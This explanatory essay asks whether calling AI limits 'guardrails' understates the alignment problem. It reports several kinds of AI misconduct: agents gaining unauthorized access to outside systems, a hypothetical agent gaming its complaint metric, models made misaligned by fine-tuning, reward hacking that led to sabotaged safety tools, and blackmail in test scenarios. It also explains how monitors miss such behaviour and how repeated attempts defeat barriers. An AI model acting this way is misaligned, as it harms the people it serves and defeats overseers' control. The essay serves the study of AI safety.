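# Why some AI safety researchers say "guardrails" trivializes the alignment problem

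## What "guardrails" and "alignment" mean in AI

In artificial intelligence (AI), "guardrails" is a loose term for almost any kind of limit, from a chatbot's filter to a law. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, object to the word. They say it implies that a system is already well behaved and needs only a barrier at the edge, when the unsolved problem is what the system aims at.

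Judging that complaint takes some knowledge of where the limits sit, because some of them alter the AI system and others never touch it.

### Four places to put a limit

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict missing or following words in billions of texts that people wrote, adjusting the numbers to make good predictions more likely. The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces most of a model's knowledge to this stage. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the numbers again so that it more often gives the kinds of answers they rated highly. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, object to this order because they think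 a model is easy to misalign if it acquires its core capabilities before it is taught human values.

When training ends, the developer freezes the numbers and deploys the model, which means putting it into a product. Users type prompts and the model replies. An AI agent also takes actions, such as sending email or running code.

Filters are programs separate from the finished model. They read the prompt before the model receives it, or the reply before the user does, and block or flag anything in a forbidden category. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, give two examples, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, which sort text into categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. Because a filter acts only on the text going in and out, the model would write the same reply without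 it. This makes filters the clearest case of an outside limit, meaning a check that blocks or restricts what a system can do without changing what it aims at. Their weakness, as Ramnauth and colleagues point out, is that coverage depends on a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples.

Trained refusals, by contrast, change the model itself. The developer trains it to decline certain requests, using either human ratings or a method called Constitutional AI, in which the model criticizes and revises its own drafts against a written list of principles. The resulting habit is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate component to remove, although a user may still find a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get around the habit. Ramnauth and colleagues describe the assurance from such training as statistical, since the training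 examples cover a small sample of all possible conversations and models often end up refusing harmless requests as well. Much of the dispute over the word "guardrails" depends on whether learning to refuse also changes a model's goals.

Company usage rules govern how people use a model. A developer's terms may forbid customers to use it for fraud, for example, and the company can close the accounts of those who do. Revising these terms does not change the model. A company may also apply a rule in the product by training the model to refuse prohibited requests or by placing written instructions before every conversation. The instructions change what the model reads but not its weights, and they do not guarantee that it will comply.

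Laws regulate the companies and public bodies that build or use AI, and their effect on the model varies. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses, such as social scoring by governments, which restricts what people may do with a model without changing the model itself. The act also sets a standard for the "statistical properties" of the data that developers of certain tools may train on, which indirectly shapes the model. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum treat both provisions as guardrails, a term they use for any fixed rule that specifies which actions a regulator allows or forbids.

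### Three research definitions

Individual researchers use the word more strictly than legislators do, but they do not agree with each other on its meaning.

Heylighen describes guardrails as trained refusals. The model "must have been taught to reject certain requests" because they violate accepted norms, such as requests for bomb-making instructions or help writing a blackmail note. Heylighen extends the idea to steps the model might take on its own initiative. For example, a model asked to save a user's job might dig up incriminating material on the user's boss, and training should rule that out too. On this account, a well-trained habit of refusing is the closest thing to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm a human.

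In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use "guardrail" to mean a second AI, separate from the agent, that they would train to explain and predict rather than to pursue goals of its own. When the agent proposes an action, the second AI estimates the probability that the action will cause various harms. If the risk exceeds a tolerance that people have set, the action does not go ahead. Bengio and colleagues propose this guardrail because the agent's aims may be bad, and it leaves those aims unchanged.

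The widest definition would cover almost everything people do to make an AI system safer. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), a framework for governing AI in clinical research and other regulated work, defines guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" that keep a system within safe, lawful and intended limits. Its examples span a system's whole life: leaving harmful or biased data out of the training set, checking inputs, filtering outputs, setting thresholds at which a human must step in, and reviewing all of this against company policy and the law.

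"The model has strong guardrails" could mean that the model itself declines bad requests, that another model monitors it, or that a hospital has completed the required paperwork. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### The word in politics

How the word "guardrails" entered AI is only partly documented. Coglianese and Crum cite legal scholars who wrote about guardrails in other areas of regulation in 2020 and 2022. They say public attention to large language models then broadened the term until people used it for "virtually any proposal for AI governance". Engineers were using it at about the same time. In 2023, the chipmaker NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for programming checks around a chatbot, and Senator Chuck Schumer called for "government-imposed guardrails". It is unclear who borrowed the term from whom, but people clearly had roads in mind.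 Coglianese and Crum quote a 2024 report by the consultancy McKinsey that introduces the idea with a comparison to the barriers along a highway.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, concerned that algorithms would speed up problems the country already had, said in 2024 that "we need guardrails". By late 2026, "guardrails" was the ordinary American term for AI legislation, including legislation not yet written. The Associated Press used the word in its own wording in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), which reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to "quickly establish guardrails" in the next Congress. Speakers sometimes specify what the guardrails would be. Senator Chris Van Hollen, running to lead the Senate's Democrats, called for "enforceable guardrails", and his plan, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate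 Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026), includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create.

President Donald Trump has used the word "guardrails" with almost no detail about what it means. After a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in May 2026, Trump spoke of working together on guardrails. When reporters asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). In September he said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but gave no specifics about potential rules, Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. In November he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", while warning against regulation that would put the United States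 far behind China. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), took this as a sign of some openness to safeguards but added that the level remained unclear.

Van Hollen and Trump can both use the word "guardrails" comfortably, so using it does not commit anyone to much. That complaint about vagueness could apply to any popular slogan. The safety researchers' objection is more specific and depends on a second term, "alignment".

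### Alignment and the alignment problem

Alignment means giving an AI system goals and values that lead it to act as people intend or would want. The alignment problem is the unsolved problem of doing this reliably, especially in systems more capable than people.

Part of the difficulty is specifying what one wants. Heylighen points out that human values are numerous, often conflict, and are mostly implicit, so nobody could write them all down for a machine. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to make an exception for food. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misspecification. The stated goal can be interpreted in a way its author never intended, and a capable system may pursue that interpretation. They compare it to drafting laws, where people with a reason to look for loopholes work hard to satisfy the letter of a rule but not its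 spirit. Even when the stated goal is perfect, a system can fail through goal misgeneralization, in which it learns a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and testing, and the difference shows only after deployment.

Suppose an insurer deploys an AI agent to handle complaints and trains it to minimize the number still open at the end of each week. The insurer also forbids it to insult customers, reveal personal data, delete records, or say anything false about a policy. The agent obeys all these rules, but it has learned that customers often give up when they have to send in one more document, so it politely asks for one more each time. Open complaints fall almost to zero. A filter blocks nothing, because every message is courteous and accurate, and the agent's training to refuse forbidden requests isn't triggered, because nobody has made one. The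 insurer wanted complaints settled, but its agent aims to get rid of them. Adding a rule against needless paperwork would stop this trick but wouldn't change the agent's aim.

With an insurer, the damage is limited and someone will eventually notice. Many safety researchers worry about the same fault in a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses the best humans at essentially every mental task. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the alignment problem for that case. He writes that people want the main benefits of superintelligent AI, but that pursuing them can lead to a loss of control. In this scenario, AI systems seek power that neither their users nor their designers meant them to have, until they dominate the planet and humans are sidelined or dead.

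Carlsmith then separates three ways of not failing. People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control, but can use them safely only for a few tasks or in extremely restrictive environments. They *solve* it if they can also safely use the agents' main beneficial abilities. The middle case is relevant to proposals for guardrails on very capable systems, because a superintelligence that is safe only inside a tight enclosure would count as handled, but people would have to get most of the benefits they wanted from somewhere else. Carlsmith's definition of a solution does not require perfect motives, however, so it leaves open how much external limits might contribute.

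Not everyone who uses the term "alignment" is thinking of superintelligence. Heylighen doubts that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future, and sees the practical alignment problem as how to stop a helpful system from accidentally harming third parties. If that is the problem, trained refusals are a large part of the solution, and "guardrails" is a fair name for them. Much of the disagreement over the word "guardrails" is therefore about which problem remains to be solved.

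### Where the objection appears in print

Few critics have written at length against the word "guardrails", and the full objection is partly a reconstruction. One of the rare direct discussions is *guardrails vs goal directedness in ai alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with AI risk publish. It distinguishes "implementing guardrails", such as emergency shutdown mechanisms, tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, from "improving goal-directedness". It describes guardrails as getting AI systems "to not do the worst thing possible". The objection relies on a similar contrast, but the post counts both activities as alignment work and does not criticize the word. Ramnauth and colleagues, by contrast, list alignment training among the existing approaches to guardrails.

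A larger literature discusses related words, chiefly "safety" and "alignment". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* calls "alignment" a dangerous word because people in the field use it in several senses. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* objects that "alignment", a term for the problem of building superhuman minds that turn out well, now often means making products that do roughly what users ask. It mentions guardrails in passing, arguing that an obedient product is not aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to build a system that breaks guardrails. The arguments in such texts apply fairly easily to "guardrails", but they were made about other words.

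In an academic article with "not guardrails" in its title, Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed barriers are too rigid for a technology with so many fast-changing uses. They want regulators to require companies to keep their systems on a "leash", under continuous human oversight. They object to a style of regulation and do not argue that the word "guardrails" trivializes alignment.

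## What the image of a roadside barrier assumes

A highway guardrail runs along a drop. Most drivers never touch it, but when a tired driver drifts out of the lane, it pushes the car back. When the metaphor is applied to AI, the road is the behaviour people accept, the drop is the harm they fear, and the guardrail is a filter, a refusal, a company rule or a law. The car is the system's capabilities, but it is less clear what the driver represents.

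In one reading of the image, the user or the company is the driver and the AI is the car. McKinsey's consultants seem to have had this reading in mind with their highway comparison. The word "guardrail" fits it well, because a car has no destination of its own. Alignment researchers are thinking of a system that picks its own steps towards a goal, so for them the AI is the driver, and the image then assumes three things.

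One assumption is that the driver wants to stay on the road. A guardrail corrects lapses. It does little to stop a driver who is trying to reach something on the other side, and nothing to stop one who stays in lane but is heading to the wrong town. The insurer's complaints agent was like the second driver, because it wore customers down with polite requests for documents without triggering any guardrail.

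The image also assumes that someone knows where the danger is. Road builders survey the cliff before they put up a barrier. Coglianese and Crum argue that a regulator who writes a fixed rule for AI needs the same knowledge and usually lacks it. For example, a rule can ban the use of race as a variable, but a model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes that correlate with race.

Finally, the barrier has to be stronger than the car. Engineers can build one that holds because they know roughly how heavy cars are and how fast they go. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, doubts that this carries over to systems much smarter than people. "They're going to have all sorts of ways to get around that," he said of companies' plans to keep humans dominant, as quoted by midian182 in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*.

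How badly these assumptions fail depends on the system. A chatbot that answers questions about train times is weaker than the company running it and has few ways to go wrong. All three assumptions are harder to defend for an agent with an email account, a budget and the ability to write software.

### Russell and the alien spaceship

The best-known attack on this way of thinking targets a different phrase, "making AI safe". The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a "conceptual trap" in his July 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*. People who use the phrase assume that AI systems simply arrive and that safety researchers start work afterwards. Russell doubted that this could work, and compared it to an alien spaceship landing on Earth and someone having to make its contents, whatever they are, safe for humanity.

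Russell wants developers to build AI systems that are safe by construction, so that a properly built system needs no testing. His model is aviation or nuclear power, where engineers understand the parts and can analyse how they fit together. He says current AI companies have chosen a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements, and then complain when regulators ask for them. He illustrated this with an invented history of flight in which the industry gives up on aeroplanes and breeds ever bigger birds. The aviation authority refuses to certify the birds because in every test they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby to abolish the rules.

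Russell's talk also gives a reason to doubt that the driver wants to stay on the road. Language models learn by imitating people, who have goals, and the simplest way to do that well may be to acquire similar goals. Russell therefore expects models to pursue human goals for themselves. For example, a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it has picked up a normal human goal that is deviant in a machine.

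The word "guardrails" does not occur in the talk, but Russell's argument still applies to it, since people add barriers to a road when the cars already exist. Russell does support some barriers, and in the same talk calls for red lines that no system may cross, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Russell grants that the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is fuzzy, and picks these cases because they are far enough on the unsafe side for people to define them reasonably clearly, so the assumption of a known edge partly holds.

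A red line differs from a roadside barrier in that developers would have to show in advance that their system will not cross it, which they can do only if they understand the system. A detector that nobody can remove and an off switch would serve as backup. Russell's alternative is far from ready. One candidate is the "assistance game", in which a machine must serve human interests without being certain what they are. That uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off. In 2024 researchers had this working in the video game *Minecraft*, but Russell said it could not yet replace ChatGPT.

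### LeCun's guardrails and a reply

Four months before Russell's talk, Yann LeCun used the phrase "safe by construction" to describe guardrails. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he proposed an architecture in which the guardrail is part of the system's objective.

The design includes a world model, a component that predicts how the world will change after a given action. The system considers a sequence of actions, predicts the state after each one and scores the result. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail costs, which LeCun defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", apply to every predicted state along the way. The system then looks for the sequence of actions that minimizes

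task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the states on the way.

LeCun's example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The goal at the top level of the planner is to reduce the distance to Paris. This sets a smaller goal for the level below, reducing the distance to the airport, which is then broken down into going down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrail costs apply at every level.

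LeCun, then at Meta, agreed with the critics about the guardrails on existing language models. At the World Economic Forum town hall *Debating Technology*, he called these models "intrinsically unsafe" because developers can only train them to respect limits, and a jailbreak can undo the training. He expected objective-driven systems to replace them within five years, with hardwired guardrails that no change of prompt could get around.

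In a 2025 LinkedIn post that midian182 quotes, LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails. He said there would also be many simpler ones, such as not running people over, and compared them to instincts or drives in animals. The image of a roadside barrier no longer fits these guardrails, because a driver who feels empathy for pedestrians does not need a fence to keep off the pavement. A machine that reliably felt empathy would have most of what alignment researchers want.

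Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, reply to LeCun in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complain that the main presentation of LeCun's idea has too few specifics to criticize in detail. LeCun gave several versions of the talk, so they may not mean the Harvard one. They mainly argue that companies grow AI systems through training and cannot choose what the systems end up caring about. In their view, a company can no more make an AI care about laws and "guardrails" than make it pursue a wonderful future for everyone.

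Researchers who object to the term "guardrails" use an analogy from evolution. Early humans might have looked as though they cared about healthy meals, because what they liked to eat was mostly good for them. In a world with Oreos, the same appetites lead people to eat unhealthy food. Likewise, training can make an AI behave in a friendly way in situations that resemble the training, but this does not determine what it will do once it is far more capable and has options that nobody tested.

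This argument only partly answers LeCun. In his slides, he calls for systems that are controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning", so an argument about what training fails to instil doesn't address the part of his proposal that he wants to hardwire. The difficulty then lies in defining the guardrail terms. A cost for hitting a pedestrian must identify pedestrians and collisions from the system's own learned description of the world, and a cost for disobedience must define obedience. LeCun lists learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. For the alignment problem itself, he recommends trial and error in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), and adds that people already know how to design objectives for "human and superhuman entities" because they write laws. Bengio and colleagues used the same comparison to make nearly the opposite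 point, that people with a reason to find loopholes find them.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument about what companies are building. They quote LeCun's 2023 prediction that nobody would give agency to systems as hard to control as language models, or connect them to the internet and let them act freely. They agree that doing so would be crazy, but point out that companies did it anyway. In October 2026 LeCun, by then running the company AMI Labs, was asking for better barriers around these agents. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view of incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right on both points, but an agent that breaks into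 another company while following its instructions is also a good example of a badly specified goal.

### Patching Grok

The supplement's clearest example of a patch over a deeper fault is in its discussion of Elon Musk's plan for a "truth-seeking" AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Musk's company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

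Musk described trying to fix this in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message, and then complained that the problem was in the underlying model. Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". It sometimes answered as if it were Musk. It was eventually instructed not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. Musk next proposed training new versions on data with contaminating material removed. This would change the model itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will work either.

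This is good evidence that written instructions are a poor way to correct what a model has learned, but much weaker evidence against barriers in general. A system prompt works only if the model follows it. A separate filter could have blocked the word "MechaHitler" regardless of what Grok was disposed to write, though it would not have changed that disposition.

### Must a limit be either outside the system or part of its aims?

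An ordinary filter limits a system from outside and leaves its aims unchanged, so a capable system with bad aims still has a reason to look for a way past it. LeCun's design builds the limit into the aims, so developers must get the system to care reliably about the right thing, which is an alignment problem. Developers therefore seem to need to solve alignment with either kind of guardrail.

The second half is weaker than it looks. Making a system care about one limited thing, such as stopping when told to, might be much easier than giving it the whole of human values. LeCun's "submission" and Russell's assistance games both depend on something like this. Yudkowsky and Soares deny it when they say that respect for guardrails and a wonderful future are equally out of reach. This is their main disagreement with LeCun and Russell, and the supplement asserts that the two goals are equally hard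 more than it argues for it. The Oreo analogy gives a reason to expect trained aims to drift, but it does not show that simple aims drift as badly as complicated ones.

Some designs fit neither half comfortably. Russell describes "formal oracles", systems whose only job is to choose the next mathematically correct step in a proof or a calculation. Strictly speaking, this is an outside limit, since it doesn't change the system's aims. But the usual worry about such limits is much weaker when the system can only make valid inferences. Russell says an oracle could not lie or try to manipulate anyone. He seems right about lying but perhaps a little optimistic about manipulation, because the system might still choose among several correct proofs.

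Russell's other suggestion takes effect earlier, before a program runs. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to attach a proof of correctness to a program so that a machine can check it. Russell would build that check into chips, which would refuse to run any program without a proof that it is safe. Someone still has to specify what the proof must show. Russell concedes that "safe" is too general a property to define, so this suggestion also depends on red lines.

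Laws can act even earlier. Coglianese and Crum remark that a complete ban is less like a guardrail than a roadblock or a "do not enter" sign, and it leaves no driver to worry about. So the dilemma does not cover every possible limit. It holds up well for the product the leading companies are selling, a general-purpose agent free to act in the world. Most ways around it involve building something narrower or building nothing, which in Carlsmith's terms would be handling or avoiding the problem.

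### What a leash assumes

Coglianese and Crum also object that a guardrail works by itself once installed, so the word suggests that people can stop paying attention. They prefer the image of a leash, which works only while someone holds it. By this they mean management-based regulation, in which the law requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan, test against it and keep updating it, while auditors check that the company is making a serious effort. They cite falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness after lawmakers took this approach elsewhere. Some fixed rules could remain, such as one requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to self-harm.

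The leash has one clear advantage for anyone worried about alignment: a dog has a mind of its own. Coglianese and Crum distinguish between an owner who trains a dog to bite, an owner who trains it badly, and a dog that refuses to obey. They want regulators to ask whether a company has conveyed suitable objectives to its AI during training, a question that the image of a steel barrier doesn't raise.

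The leash image drops the guardrail's assumption that the driver means well but keeps the one about strength, because a leash works when the person holding it is stronger than the dog. Coglianese and Crum would use a thicker leash for a German shepherd than for a tiny Cavapoo, and a very strong one for a dog with a record of aggression towards children. That advice fails if the dog can outpull its owner. It also assumes that the owner notices trouble in time, and one of their examples shows how hard this is even with a weak system. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but could not work out what she was. The human driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone.

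### Does the word mislead anyone?

Safety engineers have doubts about the image too. The University of York's 2024 white paper *AI Guardrails* examines whether the idea of guardrails oversimplifies how to control AI risks, and draws on safety engineering for more specific strategies, especially for general-purpose systems.

*Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?*, from the digital agency dxw, recounts a Slack argument among its staff over the word. One side wanted to drop it because clients hear "guardrails" and conclude that nothing can go wrong. They argued that a motorway barrier is predictable, and when it fails people can usually see where, whereas an AI guardrail may be a line in a prompt telling the model not to do something harmful, or a second AI checking the first, and nobody knows how often either will fail. The other side replied that real barriers corrode and people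 climb over them, so the metaphor is no worse than most, and that the word is now too common to replace. Both sides agreed to be open with clients about the risks, whatever they called the controls.

That account of a false sense of security is plausible, but it comes from people who sell software services and describes what their clients might think. Neither dxw nor Coglianese and Crum measured whether hearing "guardrails" makes anyone less worried. Researchers could easily test this by describing the same AI system to two groups, calling its limits "guardrails" for one and "controls that sometimes fail" for the other, and asking both how likely the system is to cause serious harm. The result is uncertain, because road builders put guardrails where there is something to fall off, and some listeners may take the word as a warning.

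## Whether outside limits can do the work of good motives

An AI system that turns against its operators needs a motive and an opportunity. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats shaping the system's motives and controlling its options as separate engineering jobs. Training is part of the first job, while sandboxes, filters, spending caps and human sign-off are part of the second.

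Developers can't easily test whether they have given an AI good motives. Carlsmith calls an input "dangerous" if it gives the system a genuine option to go rogue successfully, and "safe" if it doesn't. Developers need the system to behave well on dangerous inputs, but they can't test this by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to infer how it would behave from situations where it can do little harm, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". He proposes that developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there. They would then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they are justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs. Those instructions must rule out going rogue. Writing them is the only step Carlsmith expects to be fairly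 easy, and he isn't sure the proposal deserves to be called a plan.

An outside limit makes that inference unnecessary. If a system has no way to move money, its owner doesn't need to know whether it would steal. Limits also keep inputs safe in Carlsmith's sense, so even a researcher who cares only about motives needs them to study motives without getting hurt.

### Checks that don't rely on the agent

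Bengio and colleagues suggest several ways to limit an AI agent. Developers could use a second AI to check its actions, narrow its knowledge to one field, reduce what it can act on, or let it plan only a short way ahead.

The checker must not have goals of its own, because they might give it reasons to approve a bad action. As a further precaution, Bengio and colleagues would have it make predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist, so that it has no reason to choose a prediction for its effect on events. They expect such a system to become more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution. If so, the checker could improve along with the agent it checks, which would partly answer Hinton's doubt that any barrier can contain a much smarter system.

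That argument is about a training objective, and nobody has shown that it holds for a superhuman system. The checker would also have to learn to recognize harm, since nobody can write out every case. So it needs some alignment of its own, but perhaps much less than an agent does. It doesn't need goals, but it has to be honest and understand what people count as harm.

Some researchers are less pessimistic about giving AI good motives. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for the optimism is that models learn to understand human values well from human writing. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told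 Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Bengio and colleagues designed their guardrail for the harder case of superhuman models.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want outside defences for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing a product or phishing for passwords, so even a model with perfect motives would write it. The useful defences are in email filters and browsers, where there is more information about what is going on. Finance offers a precedent. After automated trading was thought to have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, new curbs such as circuit breakers limited the damage such trading could do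 without requiring trading programs to have better goals.

This is a strong argument about misuse, where a person has the bad intention. Extending it to AI systems with bad aims depends on two more claims: that AI will remain a tool under human control, and that risk comes mainly from deployment, which is slow in dangerous fields. Narayanan and Kapoor have evidence that deployment is slow. The health-software company Epic sold a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and failures like that make hospitals cautious. But several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while AI companies were testing their models, before customers' caution could have any effect.

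### Scattered answers and wrong goals

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), two researchers at New York University, make a bolder claim for guardrails in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They say it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from AI, and they want laws and company self-monitoring to govern how people use it.

Dhar and Sedoc base their argument on their experience with DBOT, a team of AI agents that values companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. One agent turns growth rates, margins and the cost of capital into a price per share, while others compare the company with its peers or write the report. If Damodaran were asked to value SpaceX several times in a day with no new information, he would give the same answer each time, but DBOT's answer changes. About two thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average. Dhar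 and Sedoc would trust the system much less if that range were 30%. They want regulators to set limits based on how much variation is acceptable for each use.

Variation is a real fault in a valuation tool, but it is a different fault from having the wrong goal. Statisticians split the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Variance measures how far the answers scatter around their own average, and bias is the distance from that average to the truth. If DBOT's valuations follow a bell curve, the 7% is roughly their standard deviation, and averaging 100 independent runs would shrink the scatter to about 0.7%. But if someone had trained DBOT to please clients who already own the shares, and every valuation came out 40% too high, the average of 100 runs would still be 40% too high. A regulator who checked only variance would rate that system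 as excellent despite its bias.

A wrong goal can produce bias with no variance. The insurer's agent that asks every complainant for one more document is perfectly consistent. Dhar and Sedoc's article includes an example of bias in which a new OpenAI model, apparently corrected for flattering its users, began giving gloomier answers about financial markets. They rightly count this as an unintended side effect of a fix, but disclosing the spread of the model's answers wouldn't reveal the bias.

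The two problems overlap. A model may misbehave on one run and not on the next in the same situation, so a bank or a clinic needs to know how often it misbehaves. Several of the limits Dhar and Sedoc suggest, such as age checks and risk detection for AI companions, make sense whatever causes the bad behaviour. These are ways of living with an unsolved alignment problem, which is what Carlsmith means by "handling" it.

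### What a 99.9% barrier leaves

Some invented numbers show how much an outside limit depends on what is behind it. Suppose that an AI system carries out a billion tasks, and a barrier stops 99.9% of its harmful attempts. The expected number of harmful successes is

tasks × attempts per task × share of attempts that get through.

An AI system might perform a billion tasks behind a barrier that lets through one in 1,000 harmful attempts. If the system attempts something harmful once in a million tasks, it makes 1,000 attempts and 1 succeeds. If it does so once in a hundred tasks, it makes 10 million attempts and 10,000 succeed. To limit the second system to one success, engineers would need a barrier that lets through only one attempt in 10 million.

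This somewhat understates the value of barriers, because a blocked attempt is also a warning. A system that tries something harmful once in a hundred tasks will probably hit the barrier within its first few hundred, and an attentive company would switch it off long before the billionth. Outside limits therefore work best against frequent, clumsy misbehaviour.

The calculation also assumes that 99.9% is a fixed property of the barrier. Engineers get such a figure by running the barrier against a set of test attempts, so it carries over to real use only if the real attempts resemble the test ones. They may if the system goes wrong at random, but a system that is looking for a gap will try something else when an attempt fails, and will spend most of its effort where the barrier is weakest. Even if it learned nothing between tries, about 700 independent tries against a barrier that stops 99.9%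 of them would give it an even chance of getting through at least once. A capable system would learn from its failures and need fewer. It might also wait until it had found a good opening, in which case the company would get no warning from blocked attempts.

A monitor can fail for a related reason even when the model isn't trying to defeat it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Afterwards it tried new monitors on the incident records. Monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the most serious incident. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The monitor's mistake depended on the model's, but multiplying percentages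 assumes that such mistakes are independent. Monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch the behaviour, so the design of the barrier also matters.

### Whether good conduct comes off

Outside limits would matter less if developers could add good behavior to a finished model and rely on it to last. Two sets of experiments are relevant to whether they can.

Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. When they then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice, which the original model did not do.

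In the most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Both models learned to write the same code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that secretly sabotaging a user is evidence about what kind of assistant is writing, and that training strengthened that character along with the habit of writing insecure code.

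So developers can't assume that they are changing only one habit. But the misaligned model still refused most requests that were openly harmful, and did so far more often than a model the researchers had trained to comply with such requests. Anyone who tested its guardrails by asking for something forbidden would have found them mostly working, even though its other answers had gone bad.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a related result from a November 2025 Anthropic paper, which began with cheating instead of insecure code. A model trained in real coding environments used to develop Claude went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

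The second set of experiments tried to make good behaviour carry over from training to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional workplaces where the model has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resists similar temptations. The rate fell only to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test.

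Next they kept the good behaviour but had the assistant explain it in terms of ethics and values. The best version of these explanations cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind cut it to about 1%. A different dataset, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger one, did equally well. In it, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. The model trained on it also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour.

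| What Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on | Rate of unethical choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so when it was given tools and a role in a story, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous machines. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests its good conduct was something like a separate layer that a change of name could weaken. Training on the reasons for good conduct seems to have made that conduct more robust.

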